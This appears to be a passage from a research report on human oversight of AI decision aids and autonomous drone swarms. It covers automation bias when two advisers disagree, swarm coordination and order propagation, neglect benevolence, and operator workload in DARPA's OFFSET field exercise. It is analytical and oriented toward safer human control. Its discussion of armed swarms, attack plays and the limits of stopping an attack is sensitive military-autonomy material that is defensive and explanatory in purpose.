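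These averages combine very different cases. Teams switched to the correct answer 82% of the time when both systems gave it, but switched only 45% of the time when the systems disagreed, even if one was right. If one system confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. When both systems gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one more often, over 10% of the time.

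When there was a disagreement, teams that relied on confidence scores chose correctly only 52.3% of the time, partly because a score of 90% from one system did not mean the same as 90% from another. Explanations that referred to specific clues in the question worked better.

Teams could also stop an AI from answering certain questions by itself, much as a supervisor might switch off an unreliable weapon. Eight of the nine teams gained points by doing this, but only 9% of their decisions came at the best moment, and most came too late.

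### Larger panels

Two advisers who disagree cannot form a majority, but three or more can. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested panels of one, three and five AI models with 348 people. Each participant made 50 predictions about people's income, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Every model was right 70% of the time.

In two of the three tasks, using three models gave better results than using one. In the income task, for example, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Using five models was no better than using one in any of the tasks.

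The next table covers panels of three and only those cases in which the participant had initially disagreed with the majority:

| Task | Rejected correct advice, panel unanimous | Rejected correct advice, panel split | Gave up a correct answer, panel unanimous | Gave up a correct answer, panel split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10% | 54% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 46% | 69% | 58% | 25% |
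| Dating | 41% | 63% | 68% | 35% |

When one model dissented, people abandoned correct answers about half as often, but they also ignored much more good advice. When a panel of five split three to two, the advice did not improve accuracy, and people became less confident in two of the three tasks. Two advisers that disagree are probably more like this near-even split than like a panel with a single dissenter.

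### Automation bias when time is short

Cummings warned in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004) that time pressure can make people even less likely to look for evidence against a computer's solution. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 may have been examples of this.

More than twenty years later, there is still little direct evidence from time-critical military tasks. Accident investigations cover only the cases that went badly, and investigators can rarely tell whether a crew would have acted differently without the computer. None of the three experiments with second opinions compared people under time pressure with people who had more time.

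DASH could help fill this gap if researchers inserted wrong recommendations into the simulations and counted how often crews accepted them with 20 seconds, one minute or five minutes to decide. The Air Force's releases report the speed and quality of the options, but not how often officers accepted a bad option or rejected a good one. They also report that officers came to trust the tools more, which is reassuring only if the officers also learned when not to rely on them.

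People can also be too suspicious of AI. The War Zone mentions earlier tests in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant because he believed it would endanger him. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with AI advice whose parts could agree or conflict. People overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and in about two thirds of these cases the AI had been right. More detailed displays did not help them tell correct advice from wrong.

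Professional expertise doesn't remove either problem. *Calibrating Reliance*, which covers simulations with over 300 medical professionals, describes over-reliance caused by automation bias and under-use caused by people's attachment to their first judgement. Telling supervisors to be more sceptical could therefore reduce over-reliance but increase under-use.

### Two advisers that are right 90% of the time

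Suppose that two computers classify each object as hostile or friendly, and that each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of cases and both are wrong in $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$. They disagree in the remaining 18%. When they agree, they are right

$$\frac{0.81}{0.81 + 0.01} \approx 98.8\%$$

of the time, so agreement is strong evidence.

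If the computers make identical errors, they never disagree, and their agreement is right only 90% of the time. The second computer adds nothing except false reassurance. Real systems are likely to fall somewhere in between, for example with half of each computer's errors shared. Out of 1,000 objects, the results would be:

| Errors | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Accuracy when they agree |
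|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 810 | 10 | 180 | 98.8% |
| Half shared | 850 | 50 | 100 | 94.4% |
| Identical | 900 | 100 | 0 | 90% |

As with the Patriot radars, the supervisor cannot tell from matching labels which row applies. If the two computers make identical errors, both are confidently wrong in ten times as many cases, and the supervisor gets no warning from a disagreement between them.

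Even independent advice helps only if the supervisor can resolve disagreements. Let $q$ be the share of disagreements in which the supervisor picks the right computer, and $d$ the share of all cases in which the computers disagree. If the supervisor always follows them when they agree, the overall accuracy is

$$0.9 + d\,(q - 0.5)$$

If the errors are independent, $d = 0.18$. A supervisor who guesses has $q = 0.5$ and reaches 90% accuracy, the same as with one computer, but has spent time on 180 disagreements. With $q = 0.7$, accuracy rises to 93.6%. With $q = 0.4$, it falls to 88.2%, which is worse than with one computer. This might happen if the supervisor trusts the more confident computer and it is often the wrong one.

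Tools from different companies can still make the same errors. Those in the May 2026 trial exchanged data through one piece of government software. If such software leaves out the weather, several tools may recommend the same infrared weapon on a cloudy day. Two companies can also build their tools on the same language model. In Gor and colleagues' tournaments, teams saw only nicknames for their AI partners, so they could not tell whether two partners used the same model.

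Tsuchiya and Baba's models all learned from the same 500 cases, so they could have picked up the same misleading patterns. Participants often treated a unanimous panel of models as several experts confirming each other, and when such a panel was wrong, they gave up most of their correct answers.

### Is disagreement a useful warning?

Disagreement makes people more cautious. In experiments by Lu and colleagues and by Tsuchiya and Baba, people accepted wrong advice less often when they saw a dissenting opinion. If a weapon is about to fire on a friendly aircraft, this hesitation could save the crew, and a single recommendation would give no reason to hesitate.

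But hesitation takes time and can prevent a necessary shot. Some people also use a disagreement to confirm what they already believe, as the quiz teams did when one system supported their wrong answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes, in reviewing earlier research, that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people examine its reasoning less closely.

The quiz results suggest that this is worse when people have already committed to an answer. When teams had no correct answer of their own but one of the AI answers was right, they recognised which one to trust in 83.3% of cases. A supervisor who has just told the commander that an object is hostile may find it harder to change their mind than one who has not yet given an opinion.

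I think the display should show that the tools disagree when the supervisor has time and a separate way to check, such as a camera image or a call to the pilot. It should then point to what they disagree about. A note that one tool has no weather data is much more useful than two lists of ten plans. If only 13 seconds remain, as in the air base example, there may be time to make one such check but not to compare the lists. If no check is possible, a priority rule chosen in advance may do better than a hurried guess.

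Practice could also help. Over the course of the quiz tournaments, teams went from picking the right AI in 27% of disagreements to 75%. They could see within minutes whether an answer was correct. Supervisors of real weapons may find out much later, or never, whether they chose correctly, so they would have to practice mostly in simulations, using tools that make the same mistakes as their battlefield tools.

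## Simulated swarms: what a supervisor can see and when a correction helps

The members of a swarm settle disagreements among themselves, so the supervisor mainly has to work out what the group is doing and correct any mistakes in time. Researchers have studied this mostly with simulated, unarmed robots, because repeated experiments with dozens of real ones are hard to organise.

### Four ways to coordinate a swarm

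Suppose 40 drones are searching a valley and the supervisor wants them all to keep away from a village. In *The Question of Swarms Control*, a paper for a European network of disarmament think tanks, Verbruggen (2019) distinguishes four ways the drones might coordinate.

Under centralised control, one computer gives every drone its task. The supervisor's order goes to this computer, which calculates 40 new routes and sends them to the drones. People can plan the behaviour of such a swarm fairly well in advance, but Verbruggen writes that the calculations are complex and that orders spread slowly. A drone that has lost radio contact never receives its new route and may continue towards the village. If the central computer fails, no drone receives new orders.

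In a hierarchy, the order passes through several layers. For example, a computer might send it to four lead drones, each of which passes it on to nine others. Every layer delays both the order going out and the reports coming back. If one lead drone loses contact, its nine followers also miss the order unless another drone takes over.

Drones can also coordinate by consensus, for example by voting or by bidding for tasks in an auction. The supervisor's order changes what they vote on or how they bid, such as by adding a large penalty to routes near the village. The order takes effect once enough drones agree, which can take a long time. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, simulated 50 robots that chose a site much as honeybees choose a nest. With six possible sites, the robots needed about 12,500 time steps on average and found the best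 site in 65% of runs. With 48 sites, they needed about 33,200 steps and found the best one in 39%. If a loss of contact splits a swarm like this in two, each half may reach its own decision.

Finally, drones can coordinate by following simple local rules, such as "keep your distance from the nearest drones and fly in the same direction". The supervisor can steer one drone that influences its neighbours, or mark the village as repellent on the drones' map. The swarm doesn't depend on a leader and keeps working when the link to the supervisor fails, but it will also continue an error if the link fails before a correction arrives.

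The time an order takes to spread depends heavily on how the robots pass it on. In *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, Sycara (2016) reports that a leader's order took 20 rounds of communication to spread when every robot repeated it unchanged, but 4,000 rounds when the robots only averaged their direction with their neighbours' directions, without knowing which robot was the leader. At two seconds per round, the first method takes 40 seconds and the second more than two hours.

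When each robot in a long chain repeats an order to the next, doubling the length of the chain doubles the time the order takes to reach the end. If each robot instead averages what it receives from its neighbours, the order is diluted at every step, and doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. But averaging also dilutes mistakes, and *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, a survey by Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), reports that it worked better than repetition when the robots' sensors were poor.

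The radio equipment also matters. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes a military test swarm that first communicated through fixed access points. Concrete buildings left large areas without a signal, so the engineers switched to a mesh network, in which robots can relay messages for each other.

### One order for forty drones

Command complexity describes how a supervisor's effort grows with the number of robots, $n$. Kolling and colleagues borrow the notation from computer science, where it describes how a program's running time grows with the size of its input.

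If the robots work independently, the supervisor's effort grows in proportion to their number, written $O(n)$. At 15 seconds per order, redirecting four drones takes one minute and redirecting 40 takes ten minutes. If one order redirects the whole group, the effort is the same for any number of drones, written $O(1)$.

The effort can also grow faster than the number of robots. Taranta and colleagues give the example of two vehicles pushing a box by its corners. The operator has to switch back and forth between them to keep the box straight, because each push affects what the other vehicle should do. Among $n$ robots, the number of pairs that could interfere with each other is

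$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

which is 6 for four robots and 780 for 40. A swarm can be easier to command than a group of remotely controlled robots because its members deal with most of these interactions themselves.

Real missions often fall between these cases. A supervisor who divides the swarm into $k$ groups has to command each one, so the effort is at best $O(k)$ and can grow faster if the groups interfere with each other. Fan-out limits the number of groups.

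Kolling and colleagues also list authorising each weapon release individually as an $O(n)$ task. This matters for claims that one person can command a large armed swarm. If ten drones find targets at the same moment and each approval takes 15 seconds, the supervisor needs two and a half minutes to approve all ten, even though a single order moved them into position.

### What a group order gives up

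Suppose the supervisor orders the swarm to surround a depot, and one drone leaves the group and dives at a bus. The order specified the group's formation and left the drone's movements to its software. The supervisor may have no command that stops only this drone, and may not be able to see which one it is.

It can also be hard to explain why the drone did this. Its movements depended on those of its neighbours, which depended on their own neighbours and on what each drone's sensors had picked up. Verbruggen points out that engineers often tune the members' rules by trial and error until the swarm behaves as intended, so even they may not know which rule produced which group behaviour. They can test whether every drone follows its rules, but this does not prove that the group will do what they want. Detailed logs could help investigators reconstruct the dive later, but the supervisor would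 have no time to read them during an attack.

Verbruggen describes four ways a supervisor can control a swarm: select a ready-made behaviour, change a setting such as the distance between drones, steer a leader, or place virtual beacons that attract or repel the drones. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) gives a similar list and notes that most research assumes people can program the swarm's members or communicate with them. This assumption fails when an enemy has jammed a drone's receiver.

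Verbruggen expects ready-made behaviours to be the most common method on the battlefield. They also seem easier to learn, since untrained people in an experiment that Kolling and colleagues describe did better with them than with beacons. But designers write them in advance, so the supervisor may have none that suits the situation.

Giving the supervisor more influence can make the outcome worse when the supervisor is mistaken. Ashcraft and colleagues placed traps around the best site in their simulation and had a simulated operator, unaware of the traps, send robots there. The swarm lost at most 21% of its robots when the operator used a weak beacon, which attracted only robots already exploring nearby, and at least 80% when the operator used a stronger one, which also redirected robots waiting at the base. The stronger beacon would have been better if the operator had been right about the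 site.

Limiting the supervisor's influence may make sense for suggestions about where to search, but it makes much less sense for an order to stop an attack, because a swarm that treats the order as one suggestion among many might continue. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on swarms in disaster response, also argues that meaningful control depends on whether operators can contest and override what the machines do.

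Verbruggen also sees an ethical problem, because a supervisor might have to take responsibility for a swarm that is too difficult to control. She warns that opponents will find a swarm even harder to interpret than its own supervisor does, and might mistake a reconnaissance flight for an attack. In 2019, she thought operational military swarms were still a few decades away, so her analysis relies on research in robotics laboratories rather than combat experience.

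### Why waiting can help

Researchers usually assume that independent robots perform worse the longer a person leaves them alone. But some swarms respond better to a new command if the supervisor first waits for them to settle, a property called neglect benevolence.

For example, suppose that four drones, A to D, are flying side by side with faulty compasses. The supervisor orders them north, but A flies 60 degrees too far left, B 20 degrees too far right, C 60 degrees too far right and D 20 degrees too far left. Every two seconds, each drone averages its direction with those of the drones next to it. In the table, negative numbers mean left of north:

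| Time since the order | A | B | C | D | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | −60° | 20° | 60° | −20° | 120° |
| 2 seconds | −20° | 7° | 20° | 20° | 40° |
| 4 seconds | −7° | 2° | 16° | 20° | 27° |
| 6 seconds | −2° | 4° | 13° | 18° | 20° |

If the supervisor leaves the drones alone, they end up flying together about 8 degrees to the right of north. If the supervisor instead changes the order to east after two seconds, each drone misreads the new order in the same way as before, so their directions are 120 degrees apart again and the averaging starts over.

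The drones also drift apart while their directions differ. At the start, the directions of A and B differ by 80 degrees, so at 10 metres per second the gap between them can grow by 13 metres every second. Once they are too far apart to detect each other, they can no longer average their directions, and the swarm splits. Several quick corrections can therefore split the swarm when one correction a little later might have kept it together.

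### Searching with 40 simulated robots

*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 21 people. Each participant directed 40 simulated ground robots around a 100-by-100-metre area containing 40 targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at the same time, so participants had to keep the swarm together.

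They could order the robots to stop, give them a direction, or make them pull together and keep a set distance. As in the example with four drones, each robot misread the direction slightly differently and then averaged it with its neighbours' directions every two seconds.

Everyone completed the task three times, in random order. Once there was no delay. Once it took ten seconds for an order to reach the robots and another ten for the result to appear on the screen. The third time had the same delay, but the display also predicted where each robot would be. The averages were:

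| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Orders given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Connectivity measures how well the robots' network holds together. It is zero if the swarm has split and increases as the robots have more neighbours within range.

The delay made people give fewer orders, and the swarm held together better. Walker and colleagues consider this evidence of neglect benevolence, because the robots had more time to settle between orders. But people found the most targets without a delay, when they gave the most orders and connectivity was worst. The experiment supports the claim that frequent orders reduce a swarm's connectivity, but not that waiting improves the overall result. Kolling and colleagues go further in their survey, writing that people who gave frequent commands performed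 worse.

The best waiting time also depended on what people wanted. Participants who often ordered the robots to move closer together had better-connected swarms, but these flew less accurately in the intended direction. Others rarely gave this order, so their robots agreed on a direction more often but searched less ground as a group. Both groups found about the same number of targets. For armed drones near a village, flying in the right direction might matter more than staying close together.

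### Calculating the best moment

In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) formally defined neglect benevolence and proved that it exists in a class of linear systems. According to Sycara, who worked on the proof, the proof covers all stable linear systems whose rules do not change over time. A swarm is stable if it settles down when left alone.

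A single drone shows how waiting can save time. Suppose that it is flying to its place in a formation 100 metres away and slows down as it gets closer, so that after $t$ seconds its remaining distance in metres is

$$100\,e^{-t/10}$$

The supervisor now wants a different formation, in which the drone's place is 60 metres along the same route. If the supervisor gives the new order immediately, the drone starts more slowly because its destination is closer. It comes within one metre after

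$$10 \times \ln 60 \approx 41 \text{ seconds}$$

If the supervisor waits nine seconds, the drone keeps flying quickly towards the more distant place and covers 59 metres. When the new order reaches it, it is within one metre of where it should be. Waiting saves 32 seconds, and with an immediate order the drone could not have met a 30-second deadline. Nagavalli and colleagues reached the same general conclusion, that a swarm can meet some deadlines only if the human's input comes later.

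A whole swarm is more complicated because the drones pass their new places at different times. Nagavalli and colleagues developed an algorithm that calculates the best compromise. In one of Sycara's examples with simulated robots in a room, the best time for a new order was after 20.6 seconds, and ten seconds was too early. In another, an immediate order split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal, but all of them did when the order came later. In a student project with the same title as Nagavalli and colleagues' paper, Thome (2014) demonstrated the effect with small, real wheeled robots.

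The proof shows only that waiting can help, not that it usually does. If the drone's new place were in the opposite direction, every second of waiting would take it further away. The algorithm also needs an accurate model of the swarm and a known goal, and an enemy who shoots down drones or jams their radios could quickly make the model wrong.

### Too early or too late

Neglect benevolence makes the intervention window harder to use. Suppose that a swarm needs 20 seconds to settle after an order and will attack 28 seconds after it, and that a correction takes 12 seconds to work. A correction that arrives when the swarm has just settled takes effect at 32 seconds, four seconds too late. To work in time, it has to arrive by second 16, when the swarm is still settling and might split, with some drones turning away while others carry on with the attack.

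A radio delay like the one in Walker and colleagues' experiment makes this much worse. The supervisor has to send the correction by second 6, because it takes ten seconds to arrive. At second 6, the display shows where the drones were four seconds before the original order.

Verbruggen concludes that swarms may be unsuitable for tasks that require constant control or time-critical decisions, which would rule out many military uses. This is convincing for changes of formation or direction, which drones have to coordinate with each other, but less convincing for an order to hold fire, which each drone could follow without waiting for its neighbours to agree. Designers could handle such orders separately, as in Walker and colleagues' simulation, where the "stop" command simply switched off the motors.

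The order to hold fire would still have to reach every drone. If 95% of 40 drones receive it, the other two could attack. Verbruggen cites some researchers who think it might be difficult to abort a mission once a swarm with emergent coordination starts behaving dangerously.

### When the swarm changes size

A swarm can shrink when drones fail or grow when others join it. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, studied how such changes affect the person watching.

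Hunt and colleagues showed 34 participants seven-second clips of simulated drones flying across a map. The drones had four colours, and one drone vanished between two and four seconds into each clip. After each clip, participants reported the missing drone's colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7. The researchers then compared clips that followed a change in swarm size with clips of the same swarm size that followed no change.

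In the first study, 16 people watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number changed by at most two from one clip to the next. These changes had little effect on accuracy. But people usually reported the same or a lower workload when the swarm had just grown, and the same or a higher workload when it had just shrunk. For example, ten drones tended to feel easier to watch after eight than after twelve. Hunt and colleagues suggest that small increases let people adjust gradually, while some of the strain from a larger swarm remains after a small decrease.

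In the second study, 18 people watched swarms of 8 to 24 drones, whose size changed by up to 16 drones at a time. Changes of four had similar effects on workload to those in the first study, although decreases had a weaker effect. With changes of eight or more, the differences in workload began to disappear, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases. Hunt and colleagues think a large change shocks people into a mental reset.

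The workload ratings may have a simpler explanation. People might have adjusted their previous rating too little after a small change, while a large change made them reconsider it. This would produce the same pattern even if the previous clip had no lasting effect on how hard they were working. Hunt and colleagues also call the first study's results modest and report averages and standard errors without statistical tests of the differences.

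The task was much simpler than supervising weapons. Participants gave no orders and could have guessed the colour correctly about a quarter of the time. Hunt and colleagues write that software could often detect a missing drone, and that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and solving new problems. Seven-second clips also cannot show how people cope with changes over an hour.

Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones in small steps and using larger changes to overcome leftover strain. Adding drones gradually seems sensible if the mission allows it, since large increases made people less accurate. Deliberately imposing a large change on a supervisor is riskier. A commander also has little control over how many drones the enemy shoots down at once.

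### Displays that predict and simplify

The prediction in Walker and colleagues' experiment showed where each robot would be, up to 20 seconds ahead, if it kept moving in the same direction at half a metre per second. It did not extend past the moment when the participant's latest order would take effect.

Participants found 3.15 fewer targets on average with the delay, and the prediction recovered 2.15 of them, about two thirds. The delay also made them search the areas with the most targets less thoroughly, and the prediction recovered about half of that loss. Walker and colleagues found no significant difference between the results with prediction and those without a delay, but with 21 people this does not prove that the prediction removed the whole disadvantage. Straight-line predictions would also be less useful for drones that keep turning to avoid each other or enemy fire.

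Displays can also help people choose when to give an order. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that people learned to approximate the best moment for changing a swarm's formation. They did better when the display showed the quantities the robots were trying to agree on. In another experiment that Kolling and colleagues describe, people chose whether to spread a swarm out or gather it together to cover as much ground as possible. Their choices improved from 60% to 80% correct over 50 trials.

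Showing less can be useful too. Kolling and colleagues describe a search task in which people performed about equally well whether they saw every robot's position or only the swarm's centre and average direction. Sending only the centre and average direction also takes much less radio capacity, which would be valuable under jamming.

Becker and colleagues found an even stronger effect in an online game where players moved a swarm of simulated robots with a single signal that every robot followed. Players were fastest when they saw only the robots' average position and an ellipse showing their spread. They were slower when they saw every robot, and slowest when they saw an outline around the whole swarm, because a single robot stuck behind an obstacle could stretch the outline.

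However, a stray robot was only a nuisance in this game, whereas a stray armed drone could kill someone. Suppose that 39 drones are hovering close together and one is 400 metres away, over the village. The average position moves by only

$$\frac{400}{40} = 10 \text{ metres}$$

The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is about 62 metres. A supervisor who sees only these two numbers cannot tell whether one drone is far away or the whole group has spread out a little. A display for armed swarms would therefore also need to highlight any drone that leaves the group. If many leave at once, the supervisor again has to deal with drones one at a time.

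## More than a hundred robots under one commander: the OFFSET exercise

The US military research programme OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) tested whether one person could direct a large swarm of real robots. The research agency DARPA started it in 2017 to give small infantry units up to 250 robots for missions in cities. The programme's manager, Timothy Chung, did not want hundreds of soldiers "running around with joysticks in their hands" (Steinquest, 2021, *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*).

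The final exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an army base on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. Two teams took part, one led by Northrop Grumman and the other by Raytheon BBN. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) puts their combined total at more than 300 robots. The Raytheon team measured the workload of its supervisors, whom it called swarm commanders.

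The town was about 300 metres across and had about 45 buildings. The robots had to map it, find a "high-value target" and avoid simulated enemies. Rovers drove through the streets while small drones inspected walls and roofs. The Raytheon team used commercial robots costing about $750 to $3,900 each. The team could also add virtual robots, which appeared on the commander's display and took orders like the real ones.

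### Printed tags for people and bombs

The organisers placed 1,901 printed tags around the town. The tags carried square codes similar to QR codes, and each could stand for a civilian, an enemy fighter, a bomb, a medic, a piece of intelligence or the target itself. According to Taranta and colleagues, who built the Northrop system, a robot could read an outer code from some distance, which showed, for example, that the tag represented a person. The robot had to move closer to read an inner code, which showed whether the person was friendly, hostile or harmless.

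Some tags had a Bluetooth transmitter. A "bomb" could disable a robot that came too close, and a robot with the right simulated payload could disable the bomb. Disabled rovers drove to a medic tag to return to the game, and disabled drones flew back to the launch area. Some targets required several robots with different payloads to act at the same time.

### One order, from the headset to the robots

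The commander worked in a room with no view of the swarm, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. Walker, Hamell and colleagues (2023), in *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)*, explain that the commander could order a search of a building's exterior in as few as two clicks:

1. The commander clicks on the building and then on the order to survey it.
2. The request goes to a central program called the dispatcher. It includes default settings, such as a flying height of 10 to 50 metres and a maximum of five drones.
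3. The dispatcher looks for drones that have the right cameras, enough battery and no other task, and prefers those nearby. It picks five: four whose cameras point forwards, to inspect the walls, and one whose camera points down, to inspect the roof.
4. The dispatcher sends instructions over a mobile phone network. Each drone plans its own route, flies there above the rooftops and descends to read the tags.
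5. The drones report what they find through the dispatcher, and icons appear in the commander's model. A ring around each hostile tag marks the distance at which it can disable a robot.
6. The drones return to the launch area when they have finished. If one runs low on battery before then, another can automatically take over.

If the dispatcher cannot find suitable drones, a synthetic voice tells the commander that the order has failed.

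The team called these ready-made orders tactics, a narrower version of the "plays" that engineers borrowed from sports as a way of directing machines. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, the roboticist Julie Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback, who picks a play and adjusts it to the weather and the opposing team. Before each mission, the Raytheon team combined many tactics into a plan, and the commander started each stage with a signal. On one day, the first stage contained eight tactics but sent out dozens of robots.

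The fan-out ceiling therefore limits the number of plays more than the number of robots. The dispatcher assigned most of the work, so the system was closer to centralised control than to a self-organising swarm.

A play could include the attack as well as the movement. In one play, robots surrounded a point, descended and disabled the hazard there. In another, rovers patrolled a route and disarmed any hazards they found. At Fort Campbell, disarming a hazard only meant sending a Bluetooth signal. With real weapons, the patrolling rovers would have been an autonomous weapon system, because the commander would have approved a route without knowing what the targets would be.

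### The people around the commander

Only the commander gave orders to the swarm, but many other people kept it running. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, describe roughly this division of work in the Raytheon team:

| Who | What they did |
|---|---|
| Commander | Started the stages of the plan, issued further tactics, and stopped or recalled robots |
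| Dispatcher software | Chose robots for each tactic and prevented some conflicts between them |
| Robots | Planned routes, avoided obstacles, read tags and returned when they had finished |
| Colleague in charge of the plan | Told the commander which plan and tactics to issue |
| Safety spotters | Watched the robots from the field |
| Hardware crew | Changed drone batteries, which lasted only 10 to 20 minutes |
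| Experimenter | Passed on radio messages to and from the commander |

Someone also had to walk through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive disabled drones, and for safety had to wait until many of them had landed.

The Northrop team divided the work differently. Its commander made the plan but did not control the robots directly. An operator turned the plan into orders, an engineer monitored the network and the robots' condition, and a field officer led eight or nine support staff. Taranta and colleagues write that these roles reflect how much responsibility one person could take on without being overloaded.

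They also report that one user controlled 174 robots. The whole team had 12 or 13 people, so there were about 14 robots per person. An army might need fewer people, since better batteries would reduce the work in the launch area and some of the staff were there because this was a test. But somebody would still have to diagnose faults and decide what the swarm should do next.

### How the study estimated workload

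Adams and colleagues studied two commanders, who mostly took turns, and recorded data in 12 of the team's 20 shifts. Four of the 12 took place in a hotel conference room with only virtual robots, because it was raining, and the other eight in the mock town. Shifts during the exercise lasted one to three and a half hours.

Each commander wore a chest strap that measured heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded how they spoke. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, software used this data to estimate how hard the commander was working mentally and physically, and how much listening and speaking the job required. It combined these estimates with a value for visual workload into a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload and a score of 25 or less as underload.

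Some of the inputs came from models because the equipment could not measure them or failed:

- The headset could not track eye movements, and the commanders could not wear a separate eye tracker with it. For visual workload, the researchers used an average from a model of one person supervising a single simulated aircraft.
- They also used model averages for speech in the shifts without usable recordings.
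- The noise meter malfunctioned in every shift. Even in the five shifts with valid readings, these made up only 22% of the data. The researchers filled the gaps with random values based on the valid readings.

The visual part of the score was therefore the same whether the commander was watching 20 robots or 120. This is a serious gap because the work depended heavily on vision, which one commander considered the largest part of the workload, at 35%. The fixed value also kept the score up during quiet periods, so the lack of underload in the data is weak evidence that the commanders were never bored.

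Other errors probably made the score too high. Stress raises heart rate and breathing, which the software partly interpreted as physical effort. At one point it classified a commander who was hardly moving as physically overloaded. The commanders' own ratings, which the experimenter requested about every ten minutes, averaged 33 out of 100, while the software's estimates averaged 47. But the commanders' ratings did not cover some of the most demanding moments. During one period of high workload, the experimenter skipped a rating because of a distraction.

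### Half an hour of overload

The software classified 377 of 12,181 estimates, or 3.1%, as overload. Adams and colleagues report 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the 11,804 normal estimates instead of the total. Each estimate covers five seconds, so the commanders were overloaded for about 31 minutes in almost 17 hours.

The same paper states that the commanders crossed the overload threshold "frequently", but they could cross it many times and still spend little time above it. Scores reached 60 in eight of the 12 shifts, often only briefly, and the longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

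The average also conceals large differences between shifts:

| Shift | Robots available | Share of estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | 26 virtual | 9.5% |
| 11 November, 16:30 | 26 virtual | 0% |
| 14 November | 93 real, plus virtual ones | 0.5% |
| 16 November | 91 real, 30 virtual | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00 | Up to 125 virtual, later 81 real and 30 virtual | 6.1% |
| 18 November, 13:30 | 140 real, 50 virtual | 0% |

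The highest share occurred in the hotel, with only 26 virtual robots. The shift with the most real robots had no overload, but it had two commanders, and the researchers measured only one of them. The table covers too few shifts and people to show how workload depends on the size of the swarm, but the number of robots was clearly not the only thing that affected it.

For a supervisor of weapons, the length of the peaks may matter more than their share of the total. In four minutes and 15 seconds, twelve 20-second countdowns could run out one after another. An overloaded person can still succeed at some tasks, but mistakes are most likely during these peaks.

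### What overloaded the commanders

Starting a prepared plan took little effort, although one commander found it stressful because a wrong signal could have serious consequences. Workload rose when the commanders had to write new orders or find out what had gone wrong.

On 16 November, the team tried to impress visitors by launching all 91 real robots at once, and many of them blocked each other's routes. The commander would normally have given the robots time to resolve this themselves, but stepped in early because visitors were watching. During the first 35 minutes, 16% of the workload estimates indicated overload, compared with 5% after most of the visitors had left.

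The highest score of the whole exercise came seven minutes into this shift, when the commander was trying to find out which drones were still stuck above the launch area and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or were out of action. The longest overload of the day lasted three minutes and 35 seconds. It came later, when the commander was again having difficulty understanding the state of the swarm, this time working out how many robots were still active and how many drones needed new batteries.

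The next day, the wind gusted to 28 miles per hour, stronger than the team had ever flown in. The phone network failed repeatedly, and restarting it also required restarting the dispatcher and every robot. The longest overload of the study occurred while the commander was trying to get orders to virtual robots despite these faults.

Choosing robots one by one also added greatly to the commanders' workload. The dispatcher sometimes mixed real and virtual robots in the same task, so safety spotters did not know how many drones would take off. In one shift, a commander had to pick out only the virtual drones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the spotters. Walker and colleagues write that some robots also had faults the dispatcher could not detect. The commanders remembered which robots had performed badly and selected others by hand.

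This became more common late in a mission, as faults accumulated and the remaining targets required precise positioning. Commanding a group therefore became less of an advantage as the situation grew more complicated.

The two commanders shared one shift by dividing their part of the town into western and eastern halves. The western commander thought this reduced the workload. The eastern commander found the work harder because of the extra conversation and because it was not always clear which of them had caused an event near the boundary. Each could see the other's orders only after the system had issued them, and the display did not show their purpose.

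### Were there really a hundred robots?

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!" One strength of their evidence is that the robots operated outdoors over long shifts, through wind, cold and radio failures. Simulations can include more robots more easily. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) report coordinating simulated teams of 200 aircraft, but results like this do not show how a person copes when real drones start crashing.

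However, in the recorded shifts with one commander, the total reached 100 only with virtual robots included. On 16 November, the commander sent out 74 different real robots in the first 35 minutes. After the team added 30 virtual ones, the commander deployed 103 different robots, though not necessarily all at once. The team planned to use 118 real robots on 17 November, but the network failures prevented this.

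Virtual robots were easier to supervise in some ways, because they carried out their orders automatically and never blocked each other, but they added work when the commander had to tell them apart from real ones. Supervising a hundred robots, 30 of them virtual, is therefore not equivalent to supervising a hundred real ones, but it is hard to tell how much the workload would differ.

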